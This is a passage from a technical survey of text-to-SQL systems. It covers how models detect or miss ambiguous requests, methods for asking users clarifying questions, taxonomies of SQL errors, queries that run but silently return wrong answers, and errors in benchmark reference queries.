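| GPT-5 | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41% | 75% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 65% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 68% | 39% |

GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5 and writes better SQL, but it does worse on the whole task because it notices fewer ambiguities. So getting better at SQL may not make models better at noticing ambiguity. GPT-5 finds more ambiguities partly by raising more false alarms. At the setting in the table, GPT-5 never produced exactly the annotators' list, and no model matched it on more than 14% of tasks. The errors included treating "created pull requests" as ambiguous when it had one clear meaning in the database.

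Telling a model what kinds of ambiguity to look for helps much less on ARCS than on AMBROSIA. When Hu and colleagues described each benchmark's kinds of ambiguity to OpenAI's o4-mini, its accuracy rose from 52% to 80% on a sample of AMBROSIA but only from 42% to 46% on ARCS. AMBROSIA's three kinds follow regular patterns that a model can learn to spot. An assistant for a company's own database will probably face ambiguities more like those in ARCS.

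### Does writing a query hide the ambiguity?

Arguably, requiring a formal output makes matters worse. SQL can't express "either of these", so the model has to choose one reading, and the finished query doesn't show that there was a choice. Llama 3 70B also strongly favored some readings over others. In attachment questions, where a phrase could describe one noun or both, it applied the phrase to both in more than 97% of the answers that matched a valid reading. With words like "each", it chose a separate list for each thing over the items they all share in more than 80% of cases. A user who meant the less frequently chosen reading would get a valid query and a plausible table that answer a different question.

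But an answer in English can also leave unclear which reading the model used. A reply that begins "Here are the $150 wellness programs and day spas" repeats the ambiguity, so the reader can't tell whether the price condition applies to one table or both. The query shows this, but that helps only if the overseer thinks of the other reading.

The advantage is much clearer with two queries, because a database can run both and compare the results, whereas it can be hard to tell whether two English paraphrases mean different things. In the wellness programs example, which Yin and colleagues took from AMBROSIA, one reading returns two rows and the other returns six, a difference people can see without knowing SQL. Formalising a request therefore hides its ambiguity unless the system also looks for a second query that fits.

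### Looking for a second reading

Simply asking a model for several queries works poorly. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the alternatives were mostly trivial variations on the first query, with a different grouping or a misspelt column name.

Yin and colleagues designed AIR to make a language model find readings of a request that differ in substance. One model instance states the most likely reading in English. A second instance receives that reading and must find a different one that the request also supports. The system translates both into SQL, runs them, and drops one if the results are the same. If the results differ, another instance writes a question for the user that shows both readings and their results. The system keeps looking for further readings until it finds nothing new or reaches a limit, five by default.

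On AMBROSIA, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, AIR produced the exact set of correct results, with nothing missing or extra, for 49% of questions. IntentRL always writes five queries, so it gave surplus results on 76% of questions and produced the exact set for 20%. However, IntentRL found more of the correct readings when it could see the full database. Which system is better depends on how harmful a missed ambiguity is compared with a false alarm. Yin and colleagues point out that a missed ambiguity can silently lead to a wrong answer, while a false alarm leads to one unnecessary question. That favours searching widely, up to the point where users start clicking through the questions without reading them.

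AIR took about 40 seconds per request, and Yin and colleagues did not test whether people understood its questions.

Sometimes a model doesn't have to choose between readings of a request. If "revenue" could be gross or net, it can return one table with both columns, and ARCS accepts this as correct. This works for a couple of readings of a single figure, but with more, the table would soon become unreadable.

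### Asking the person

Asking the user to clarify a request helps a great deal when the user has an answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks with an average of 3.6 annotated ambiguities each. The study included only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the clarifications, so nearly every failure came from how it handled the ambiguity. The agent's accuracy was 22.8% when it had to answer immediately and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question a simulated user.

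Many of the correct answers were still partly guesses. The agent asked 2.3 questions per task on average, and the outcomes were as follows:

| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct, after asking about every ambiguity | 33.9% |
| Correct, with at least one ambiguity never raised | 40.4% |
| Wrong, with at least one ambiguity never raised | 17.0% |
| Wrong, after asking about every ambiguity | 8.7% |

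In the second row's tasks, the agent assumed something without checking and happened to be right. An overseer who compares the query with the intent will find nothing wrong, and may conclude that the agent understands requests better than it does. The same habit of guessing produces a wrong answer when a later user means something else.

Li and colleagues found that the agent could often identify the questions it should ask but didn't ask them all. When told to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 per task and asked 3.3. After a few replies it tended to become confident and start writing SQL without ruling out the remaining questions. Their remedy, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a list outside the model and blocks the final query until the agent has asked or explicitly dropped each one. With PlanPool, the agent asked 4.2 questions per task. The share of correct answers with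 every ambiguity covered rose to 49.1%, and the share of wrong answers with an ambiguity left unraised fell to 8.2%.

A cruder method is to require the agent to ask more questions. Accuracy was 64.9% with a target of two questions and 88.9% with a target of ten. But with a target of ten, the agent asked 2.9 questions per task that didn't matter much and 1.8 that the simulated user couldn't answer. Unlike the simulated user, a real one might get annoyed and give up before the tenth question, or start agreeing to anything.

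The form of the questions also affects how much effort they take to answer. Hu and colleagues propose a panel with a multiple-choice question for each ambiguity and a slider for each threshold. A list of complete readings grows quickly, since four ambiguities with two readings each make sixteen combinations. With o4-mini, the panel reached 42% accuracy on ARCS, compared with 44% for an open-ended conversation and 29% for a list of complete readings. The panel took about half as much effort as the conversation, measured by how much text the simulated user read and wrote. Hu and colleagues also report that people in a small separate study of the interface found the panel less mentally demanding and less frustrating.

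AmbiSQL also uses multiple-choice questions, such as whether "Fresno" means the city or the county, and then rewrites the request before passing it to a text-to-SQL system. Ding and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 42.5% to 92.5%. They tested it on only 40 requests, all chosen for being ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how often AmbiSQL would interrupt someone whose request was clear.

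### Choosing which question to ask

If users will tolerate only one or two questions, the system should ask the most useful ones first. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates several candidate queries, gives each a probability, and chooses the question whose answer is expected to remove the most uncertainty.

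The paper's example is the request "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales". Four candidate queries have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. They differ on whether 2020 itself counts, which columns to show, and whether to include the marketing department. Only the last candidate includes marketing, so a question about departments would most likely confirm that marketing is excluded, which already had a probability of 0.8. A question about 2020 splits the probability 60 to 40, so either answer rules out at least 40% of it. By the paper's measure, the expected gain is 0.97 bits for the question about 2020 and 0.72 bits for the one about departments.

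Qiu and colleagues tried this on 290 Spider questions for which none of the model's candidate queries was a strong favourite. Accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 70.1% when the system picked its questions for the user at random. The simulated user answered from the benchmark's reference queries, so it was never confused or mistaken.

A question that divides the candidates evenly is still pointless if every candidate gives the same result. AskWise therefore asks about a choice only after it has found two runs that differ in that choice alone and return different answers. In the revenue example, if the user says that only completed orders count, AskWise doesn't need to ask about the pending order's missing amount. Liang and colleagues tested AskWise on 120 generated sales tasks, each with one choice about the user's meaning and three about duplicate records. Asking about every choice took four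 questions per task, 79% of which were irrelevant to the answer. AskWise reached the same correct answers with fewer than one question per task on average.

All of these methods can choose only among readings that the model has proposed. The AskWise paper tests this limit on 155 AmbiQT questions, for which two models proposed up to four queries each. Of the 208 distinct reference answers, one model's proposals missed 67 and the other's missed 62. A user who wanted one of the missed answers would have been offered only wrong options, even if the question was perfectly chosen. AmbiSQL partly deals with this by letting users type in further conditions, but they must first notice that something is missing.

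### Misread, unclear or undecided

Three situations can produce a query that doesn't give the person what they want, and an overseer needs to respond differently to each.

The model may have misread a clear request, as in the query that used `age <= 30` to count singers under 30. An overseer can correct this kind of mistake using only the request and the query.

A request may be unclear even when the person knows what they mean. The person who asked about every singer's concerts may have meant the shared concerts. A colleague or an automatic verifier could notice that the sentence has two readings but could not tell which was intended, so someone would have to ask. The premise that the person has a definite intent still holds in this case.

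The person may instead be undecided. Someone who asks for "high" transactions often has no number in mind, and a manager who asks for revenue may never have considered refunds. Qiu and colleagues distinguish forming an intention from putting it into words, and observe that most text-to-SQL research deals only with the words. Their own method still looks for one intended query among the candidates, and the simulated users in these experiments also have one intended query. For ARCS, the researchers picked a reading at random for each task and had an annotator fix the thresholds, so the simulated user always had an intent to report. The simulated user in the experiments by Li and colleagues comes closest to an undecided person because it sometimes had no answer to give, though a real person in that position would probably make one up on the spot.

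The system can help an undecided person form an intent, though it can't recover one that doesn't exist yet. Hu and colleagues' sliders do this well for thresholds, because the user can move the cutoff and see which transactions drop out. Someone who sees the consequences of a definition may realise that it isn't what they need.

People may choose a definition because they like its result. Both AIR's questions and the ARCS panel let the user see what each reading returns before choosing. A sales manager who sees $150 next to one definition of revenue and $100 next to another has a reason to prefer the first, even if the second is the better definition. If the manager chooses the first for that reason, the query will still match the stated intent exactly, and an overseer who compares the query with the intent will approve it. Hiding the results until the user has chosen would prevent this,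 but seeing them is the easiest way to understand how the readings differ.

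## Kinds of error in generated SQL

Even when the person asking has a definite intent, an overseer will catch a wrong query only if the mistake has some visible sign, and whether it does depends on the kind of mistake. Researchers have sorted thousands of wrong queries into taxonomies, which list error types and give rules for telling them apart. Counts of each type help overseers decide which parts of a query to read most closely and help developers decide which mistakes to have software handle.

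### How researchers build a taxonomy

In *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023) classified the mistakes of three text-to-SQL models. Four of the researchers compared 40 wrong queries with their reference queries, noted the errors and agreed on a first list of error types. They then labelled three more batches of 40, revising the list after each, and two of them labelled the remaining queries.

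To check that the labels don't depend on who assigns them, researchers measure how often annotators agree, allowing for luck. The usual measure is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of labels on which the annotators agree and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Ning and colleagues reached 0.69 after the last trial batch and 0.76 on the full set, which by a common convention counts as substantial agreement.

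The annotators knew that every query was wrong and had the correct one beside it, so their high agreement doesn't mean that they could have found the errors unaided. An overseer has neither advantage. Even with both, Shen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, spent about 840 person-hours on 4,602 wrong queries, or about eleven minutes per query, including the time they needed to build the list.

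### Where the error is and what the model misunderstood

Ning and colleagues label each error by the clause that contains it, such as `WHERE` or `JOIN`, and by what the model got wrong: a table, a column, a value, a condition, an aggregation function such as `SUM`, or whether the query needed a particular clause or keyword. The query that used `age <= 30` to count singers under 30 has a condition error in its `WHERE` clause.

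Their counts are out of date, since the three models (SmBoP, BRIDGE and GAZP) are much older and weaker than current ones. On 2,288 Spider questions, excluding the hardest, SmBoP got 81% right, BRIDGE 63% and GAZP 54%. Of SmBoP's wrong queries, 48% had an error in `WHERE`, 23% in `SELECT` and 18% in `JOIN`. SmBoP's most common error of meaning was a wrong value, often wrong only in its capitalization. GAZP more often left out a clause or added an unnecessary one.

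A kind of error can be rare overall but common in the queries where it can occur. `UNION`, which combines the results of two queries, was involved in only 2% of SmBoP's wrong queries. But when the correct query needed a `UNION`, SmBoP got that part wrong 56% of the time. A request that calls for an unusual construction may therefore deserve a second look.

Some errors were also very small: 11% of SmBoP's wrong queries and 20% of GAZP's differed from the reference query by only one word. Someone skimming a long query could easily miss an error that small.

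The models often failed on the same questions. Of the 431 questions SmBoP failed, at least one other model failed 350, and both others failed 276. But all three models made the same kind of misunderstanding on only 4.3% of those 276 questions. For example, when asked to show all product sizes, SmBoP returned the products' colours, while BRIDGE and GAZP returned the sizes with duplicates. Comparing several models' results would therefore reveal many shared failures. Taking a majority vote is riskier, because two of the three models in this example agreed on a result that the benchmark counts as wrong.

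### What someone must know to notice an error

Shen and colleagues studied 12,340 queries from four systems that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They found errors in 37.3% of the queries, with rates of 47.8% on the BIRD benchmark and 26.8% on Spider, which is easier. Their taxonomy has 27 types of error in seven categories (an earlier version had 29 types). The categories differ in what someone has to know to notice the error.

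Syntax errors include calls to functions that don't exist, and schema errors include references to columns that a table doesn't have. The database normally rejects both. Queries with logic errors run, but they look suspicious whatever the question was. For example, one query returned 1 instead of 1.416 because the database program SQLite drops the fraction when it divides two whole numbers. Convention errors conflict with the data. One system searched for "legal" in a column whose only values are "Legal", "Banned" and "Restricted", so it found nothing.

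These four categories contain 13 types of error, and a person can find all of them without reading the request. They made up about 26% of the errors on each benchmark. To notice a semantic error, a person needs both the request and the schema. For example, when asked whose post was the most popular, one system wrote a query that returned the number of views instead of a name, a mistake that a person could notice only by reading the question.

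The boundaries between these kinds of error are less clear in practice. Shen and colleagues describe logic errors as obvious even to someone who doesn't know the database, but their detection program, MapleDoctor, confirms some of them by checking the data for missing values and running parts of the query.

The last two categories show the limits of this classification. Shen and colleagues define an error by the edit that would fix it, but more than a third of the errors went into a category for leftovers, mostly because the query was so far off that it needed a complete rewrite. The other category, "not an error", contains the 1,905 queries, out of 12,340, that the benchmark wrongly or doubtfully marked as failures. In about half of these, the expert's reference query was wrong.

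### Can models find the errors?

*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on queries that run. CodeS, a model trained to write SQL, produced 667 wrong queries on BIRD, and 658 of them ran. The paper's test set has 2,018 queries, 1,019 correct and 999 wrong. Two doctoral students labelled the wrong ones using 9 categories and 31 subcategories, with a kappa of 0.78.

Six language models from 2024 and 2025 had to judge whether each query matched its question. Their average accuracy was 75.16%, when guessing would have given about 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash shared the top score but made opposite kinds of mistakes:

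| Model | Accuracy | Wrong queries it caught | Correct queries it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 85.3% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.8% | 67.3% | 86.2% |

GPT-4o's results look worse outside the test set, where fewer queries are wrong. If 20 of every 100 queries were wrong, at these rates it would flag 17 of them along with 25 of the 80 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

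Liu and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of error. Overall, the models did best on wrong conditions and values, and worst on subqueries (queries inside other queries) and a mixed group of other errors. GPT-4o's results for some of the subcategories were:

| Error | How often GPT-4o named it |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a condition stated in the question | 67% |
| Joins tables on the wrong columns | 58% |
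| Uses a wrong value | 49% |
| Uses a wrong column | 33% |
| Uses a wrong table | 15% |
| Leaves out a condition the question only implies | 14% |
| Omits or wrongly adds `DISTINCT` | 7% |
| Uses the wrong kind of join | 0% |

These figures understate how often GPT-4o noticed a problem, since it could reject a query for the wrong reason. The gap between stated and implied conditions is still informative. One can find a missing stated condition by checking whether the query reflects each phrase in the question, but an implied condition has no phrase to check.

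None of the six models ever named the wrong kind of join. Suppose someone asks for a list of every singer and the number of concerts each has given. The plain `JOIN` used earlier drops Cleo, who has given none, so the query needs a `LEFT JOIN`, which keeps singers without a match. The query with the plain `JOIN` uses the right tables and columns, and nothing in its result shows that a singer is missing.

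Experts make such mistakes too. With help from GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues found 106 wrong reference queries in BIRD's development set, 6.9% of the total, and confirmed them by hand. They found another 16 in Spider's. One of the Spider queries answers a question about countries with a "greater surface area than any country in Europe" by comparing each country with Europe's smallest. Liu and colleagues say it should use the largest, which is the more natural reading, but "any" can also mean "at least one". Deciding what counts as an error can therefore require choosing between readings of the question.

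### Who can report the error

*TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) divides errors into two kinds. The database's compiler checks each query before running it and reports syntax errors. The paper's example is from Snowflake, a commercial database that converts unquoted names to capitals, so a query can fail to find a table with a lower-case name. Semantic errors get past the compiler, and finding them requires comparing the result with the correct one or having a person check it. One of its examples is a query for the "top product" that returns a single product when the user wanted to include ties.

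The table below applies the four schemes' definitions to faulty queries on the singer database. A dash means the scheme has no type for the error or excludes such errors.

| Request | Fault in the SQL | Ning and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts per performer, on average | calls `DIVIDE`, which SQLite lacks | – | syntax | – | syntax |
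| Each singer's fee | asks for `fee`, but the column is `annual_fee` | `SELECT`, column | schema | – | syntax |
| Concerts per performer, on average | divides 3 by 2 as whole numbers and returns 1 | – | logic | function | semantic |
| Who sang in c1? | searches for `'C1'` | `WHERE`, value | convention | value | semantic |
| How many singers are under 30? | `age <= 30` | `WHERE`, condition | semantic | operator | semantic |
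| Names of singers under 30 | no `WHERE` clause | `WHERE`, missing clause | semantic | condition | semantic |
| How many singers have performed? | counts the rows of `singer` | `SELECT`, table | semantic | table | semantic |
| Who charges the most? | returns 100 instead of Ana | `SELECT`, column | semantic | attribute | semantic |
| What is the average fee? | `SUM` instead of `AVG` | `SELECT`, aggregation | semantic | function | semantic |
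| Who is the cheapest singer? | takes the first row without sorting | `ORDER BY`, missing clause | semantic | clause | semantic |
| Who charges more than average? | compares with 80 instead of calculating the average | `WHERE`, value | semantic | subquery | semantic |

There is no standard list. *ErrorLLM* (2026), for instance, uses 12 types of its own.

The division by Chen and colleagues is the most important starting point for an overseer. An error that the compiler reports takes time to repair, but it can't mislead anyone because the query returns no result. The clause containing the error matters less, since a fault in `WHERE` may be a misspelt column, which the compiler catches, or a wrong comparison, which could put a wrong result in someone's report.

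But their semantic group is too broad to be much use in planning oversight. It contains nine of the eleven faults in the table, and some are far easier to find than others. Software can find the whole-number division without knowing the request. A reader can catch `age <= 30` with just the request and the query. Errors like `age <= 30` are the best argument for showing people the query, but they would fit neither category if errors were split into those the compiler reports and those that can only be found by knowing the right answer.

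It would be more useful to sort the errors that get past the compiler by the easiest way to find them. Software with access to the data can look for logic and convention errors. A person with the request and the schema can look for wrong columns, wrong comparisons and missing conditions, using the clause labels from Ning and colleagues to decide where to look first. Finding other errors requires someone who knows how the organisation records its data. If the request was unclear, only the person who made it can say whether the query is wrong.

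### What changes as models improve

The errors that databases report have fallen fastest. Shen and colleagues ran one system, MAC-SQL, on the same BIRD questions with GPT-3.5 and then with GPT-4o:

| Category | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | 96 | 17 | −82% |
| Convention | 73 | 33 | −55% |
| Semantic | 304 | 156 | −49% |
| Unclassified or rare | 290 | 215 | −26% |
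| Logic | 23 | 27 | +17% |
| All errors | 786 | 448 | −43% |

The share of semantic errors fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, because the number of unclassified errors fell even more slowly than the number of semantic errors. The share of syntax and schema errors fell from 12% to 4%.

The remaining errors were harder for software to find. MapleDoctor, which works mainly from the query, the schema and the data, flagged 52% of the wrong queries that MAC-SQL generated with GPT-3.5 on BIRD, but only 31% of those it generated with GPT-4o. On Spider with GPT-4o, it flagged 15 of 182 wrong queries and raised 22 false alarms.

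Chen and colleagues provide more recent figures. They gave three models 113 questions from a benchmark for Snowflake, took four queries per question, and let each model use the compiler's messages to repair its syntax. The results, as shares of all the queries, were:

| Model | Still doesn't compile | Runs but is wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-2.0-lite | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 32% | 43% |
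| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 34% | 62% |

The share of all queries that ran but were wrong stayed at about a third across models, and nearly all the improvement came from fewer queries failing to run. These silent errors made up a little under half of Doubao's failures and 90% of GPT-5.5's. The stronger models did reason better about the data, since the share of wrong queries among those that ran fell from 53% to 36%. But they also got many more queries to run, and some of those were wrong.

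Repairing syntax can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues' system, Tahoe, learns short hints from past mistakes and adds them to the model's instructions. On 434 questions it had not learned from, the hints cut GPT-5.5's compile failures from 9.8% to 0.9%. Correct queries rose only from 56.2% to 58.1%, so queries that ran but were wrong rose from 34% to 41%. In the table of faulty queries, for example, replacing the non-existent `DIVIDE` with a division sign makes the query run, but the user then gets 1 instead of 1.5 and no error message.

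Other tests of recent models had similar results. Tummalapenta and Addanki (2026), in *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL*, had three Claude models write 21,000 queries in conversations about business data, with reasoning switched on. They found no syntax errors and only one or two other execution errors. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote explanatory text before its SQL, but nearly every other failure was a query that ran and returned a wrong result. The tests used SQLite and questions generated from templates, which probably made valid SQL easier to write. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) describes a system that returned error messages to Claude Opus 4.6 for correction. Apart from timeouts, this left only one execution error, but it did not reduce semantic errors.

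Better methods can also raise the share of errors that are semantic, even with the same model. *Reward Blindness* (2026) compares four systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts from an error detector called SQLens. With a plain prompt, 86% of the wrong queries had semantic errors, compared with 99% in the most accurate system.

However, the trend depends on the database. Each database has its own dialect of SQL, and models have presumably seen far more of some dialects than others. *UniQL* (2026) reports that syntax and function errors made up 8.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures in Microsoft's dialect, but more than 56% in the dialects of Druid and Teradata. A company that uses an unusual database may therefore still see many error messages.

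The testing software can also distort the counts. *DRL* (2026) first counted 93 general execution errors by GPT-4o on 1,000 questions, then 38 after a defect in the test program was fixed. Semantic and filter errors fell from 310 to 254 but remained the largest group.

### What the best models still get wrong

*PV-SQL* (2026) sorts the failures of six models on BIRD by cause. Misreading the database accounted for 41.3% of failures and misreading the question for 24.8%. GPT-4o classified the failures and was right in 88 of the 100 cases the researchers checked.

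*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most accurate system with a detailed breakdown of its errors. The researchers trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on corrected examples, and it reached about 93% on two corrected versions of a BIRD test set, level with the benchmark's figure for human experts. Two of the researchers then reviewed its 64 remaining failures, which include some questions it got wrong in both versions.

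The researchers blamed 44 of the failures (69%) on questions with more than one reasonable reading. For instance, when asked to list a recorded lap time, the model returned it in minutes and seconds, while the reference query returned milliseconds. The researchers were judging their own model and might have been inclined to blame the questions. Still, many of the disagreements they describe are about the form of the output, which a user could easily notice and correct.

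The other 20 failures were the model's own mistakes, though few of the queries looked incoherent. In 12 of them, the model left out a condition that the database required or misunderstood how the database stored its values. One question asked for the codes of schools with more than 500 students. The table also contained rows that weren't schools, which the reference query excluded by requiring a school name. The model's query used the right table, columns and threshold, but it also returned the extra rows. An overseer who compared that query with the question word by word would approve it, because the question doesn't mention rows that aren't schools.

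## Queries that run cleanly and answer a different question

The query that returned extra rows alongside the schools raised no error, and no database would have raised one. A database parses a query, looks up its tables and columns, and checks data types and the account's permissions. It can also stop a query partway through, for example when it exceeds a time limit. But the database never receives the English request, so it can't check the query against it.

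A stricter database wouldn't solve this, because whether a query is right depends on the request. The earlier query with the plain `JOIN` correctly lists the singers who have performed, but it misses Cleo if the request is for every singer. The query, schema and data are the same in both cases, so a check that uses only these can't detect the error.

### Four wrong answers from the singer database

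Replacing `JOIN` with `LEFT JOIN` brings Cleo back, but the count can still be wrong:

```sql
SELECT singer.name, COUNT(*)
FROM singer
LEFT JOIN performance ON singer.id = performance.singer_id
GROUP BY singer.id, singer.name;
```

This returns 2 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 1 for Cleo, who has never given a concert. The database joins the tables before it counts, and the joined rows look like this:

| name | concert_id |
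|---|---|
| Ana | c1 |
| Ana | c2 |
| Ben | c1 |
| Cleo | NULL |

`NULL` marks a missing value in SQL. `COUNT(*)` counts rows, including Cleo's one row, which has no concert in it. `COUNT(performance.concert_id)` counts only values that aren't missing, so it correctly gives Cleo 0.

The half-repaired query is arguably worse than the original. Someone who knows the singers may notice that Cleo is missing from a list, but the wrong 1 next to Cleo's name looks just like the correct 1 next to Ben's.

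Joins can also distort totals. Suppose someone asks what the singers charge per year altogether, and the model writes

```sql
SELECT SUM(singer.annual_fee)
FROM singer
JOIN performance ON singer.id = performance.singer_id;
```

The answer should be 230, the sum of 100, 50 and 80, but the query returns 250. Ana has two rows after the join, so Ana's fee counts twice, and Cleo's doesn't count at all. The extra 100 and the missing 80 nearly cancel, so the total is only 9% too high.

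This join is wrong only because `annual_fee` holds a fee per year. If it held a fee per concert, Ana would have earned 100 for each of two concerts and Ben 50 for one, and 250 would be the correct total. The column's name is the only clue in the schema that the fee is annual, and many real columns have less helpful names.

The fourth case is the request for the youngest singer:

```sql
SELECT name FROM singer ORDER BY age LIMIT 1;
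```

The query keeps only the first row after sorting, so it returns either Ben or Cleo. SQL doesn't specify the order of tied rows, so even adding an index may change which one it returns. If the person wants everyone of the lowest age, the query needs the condition `WHERE age = (SELECT MIN(age) FROM singer)` instead.

| Request | Fault | Result | Intended result | The fault does no harm if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
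| Concerts per singer | plain `JOIN` | Ana 2, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 1, Cleo 0 | every singer has performed |
| Concerts per singer | `COUNT(*)` after `LEFT JOIN` | Ana 2, Ben 1, Cleo 1 | Ana 2, Ben 1, Cleo 0 | every singer has performed |
| Total annual fees | needless `JOIN` | 250 | 230 | every singer has performed exactly once |
| Youngest singer | `LIMIT 1` | Ben or Cleo | Ben and Cleo | one singer is the youngest |

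Such queries can easily pass testing. If every singer in the test database has performed, the first two queries will return only correct answers. The errors will begin when someone adds a singer who has not performed yet.

None of the four results looks odd. A careful person could check them by hand in a database of three singers, but nobody would with three thousand. The easiest symptom to notice is an empty result, as when a query searches for `'C1'` instead of `'c1'`, but even that doesn't prove there was a mistake. *SafeQL* (2026) points out that many benchmarks treat empty results as errors, although a correct query can return nothing. For example, a correct query for Cleo's concerts returns an empty table.

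Mistakes with joins, totals and ties make up a substantial minority of silent errors. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) classifies 288 semantic errors made by text-to-SQL models. Of these, 129 were wrong filters, such as `age <= 30` when the question asked for singers under 30. Another 44 were wrong joins, 31 were wrong aggregates such as sums and counts, and 19 were wrong orderings or limits. The rest were wrong groupings, set operations and output columns.

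### How often a wrong query raises an error

Few wrong queries now produce an error message. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tested models that a company can run on its own computers. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, got another attempt whenever its query failed to run, but it still got 672 BIRD questions wrong. Of those 672 queries, 640 (95%) ran, 24 failed, and eight involved problems with the reference query. The paper concludes that further progress would need feedback about meaning, because few error messages remain to learn from.

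In *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark* (2026), Ekrem Sarı of the research firm AIMultiple tested 83 models on 759 BIRD questions, letting them try out queries before submitting one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's answer differed from the reference answer on 346 questions, but only five of its queries failed to run. Many of those 346 answers were acceptable, and a jury of other models attributed only 105 of the mismatches to errors by Gemini. That is still about twenty errors for every query that failed to run.

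The astronomy system mentioned earlier shows the benefits and limits of correcting failed queries. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* describes this text-to-SQL system, built for ALeRCE, a Chilean-led service that processes alerts from a telescope survey of the sky. ALeRCE's database has 25 tables and 304 columns. Its team and ten astronomers supplied 110 realistic questions, an SQL expert wrote the reference queries, and the researchers reserved 52 questions for the final test.

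When a query fails, the system asks the model to correct it once, with different instructions for timeouts, for names that don't exist, and for other errors. This removed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's execution errors other than timeouts and made more answers correct. On simple questions, when the model wrote each query directly, the share of queries that returned exactly the right rows rose from 84% to 94%.

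But semantic errors remained. The best method tested, which had the model select tables and plan harder queries before writing them, returned exactly the right rows for 97% of simple questions, 44% of medium ones and 59% of hard ones. The medium and hard groups had only ten questions each, so those figures are rough. Some semantic errors occurred because the model confused columns with similar names or lacked knowledge of astronomy.

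Errors in a query's meaning usually produce no error message, but a timeout sometimes exposes them. A query that leaves out a condition can request so much data that it exceeds ALeRCE's two-minute limit, and the user then learns that something is wrong. On a small database, the same query would finish quickly and return too many rows.

An overseer can't rely on error messages to show that a query departs from what was intended. The only other signs are in the result and the query itself, which someone has to inspect.

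### Marking a query by its result

Researchers know that a silent query is wrong only because they have something to compare it with. Most use execution accuracy, which over *N* questions is

$$\text{EA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{Q}_i(D_i) = Q_i^{*}(D_i)\right]$$

Here *Q̂ᵢ* is the model's query for question *i*, *Qᵢ\** is the expert's reference query, and *Dᵢ* is the test database. The bracket is 1 if the two queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. Comparing results is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, since there are many ways to write the same query. But this measure can still credit a wrong query or penalise a right one.

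A wrong query can match by luck. The correct answer to "How many singers have performed?" is 2, for Ana and Ben. The query

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer WHERE age < 30;
```

also returns 2, for Ben and Cleo, so it would count as correct. Alrashed and colleagues found a real example in BIRD, where a question asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query counts the rows for the county, while the model's query counted the different city names. Both gave the same number because no city in Orange County appears twice. For Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 different cities, the reference query would give more than twice the right number. In this case the expert's query is the one that matches by luck.

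Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, sampled 100 BIRD questions at random and had to change the data for six of them so that wrong queries would no longer pass. One question asks for the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the reference query sorted them alphabetically, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. The existing data did not expose this fault, so the researchers added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes. The changes to the data had little effect on how the tested systems ranked. The rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means an identical order.

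The opposite failure often comes from small differences in what a query returns. Sarı's benchmark includes the question "Which state is 'Mercer University' located in?" Two models returned Georgia along with the university's name and city, but the reference result contains only the state. Another two searched for any institution with "Mercer" in its name, so they also returned a community college in New Jersey. Strict comparison scored all four models zero. An overseer would have no trouble with the extra columns but could be misled by the extra college, especially in a longer list.

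### When the expert's query is wrong

A correct query is also marked wrong if the reference query is wrong. Zhong, Snell and colleagues found many wrong reference queries while testing APEL, a tool that lets people choose a query by its output. For 240 Spider questions, two of the researchers looked at small databases and picked the result that each question called for. Where their choice differed from the result of Spider's own query, they examined that query. They changed it only if they thought their answer was strictly better, kept the original when the question was ambiguous, and wrote down their reasons.

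They corrected 61 of the 240 queries, and the corresponding author of Spider endorsed the corrections. Judged against the corrected queries, the original experts had been right 75% of the time. Their accuracy was 93% on the questions classed as easy in Spider and 50% on the hardest.

Two of the four faults on the singer database are among the kinds of mistake Zhong and colleagues describe. One Spider question asks for each singer's name and number of concerts. The expert used a plain join, which leaves out singers with no concerts. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert sorted by age and kept one row, which leaves out anyone tied for youngest.

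Other reference queries did not allow for all the values a column could hold. To count the countries with a republican government, the expert searched for the exact value "Republic", which misses any country listed as a "Federal Republic". Queries for a maximum could also give wrong answers if some values were missing.

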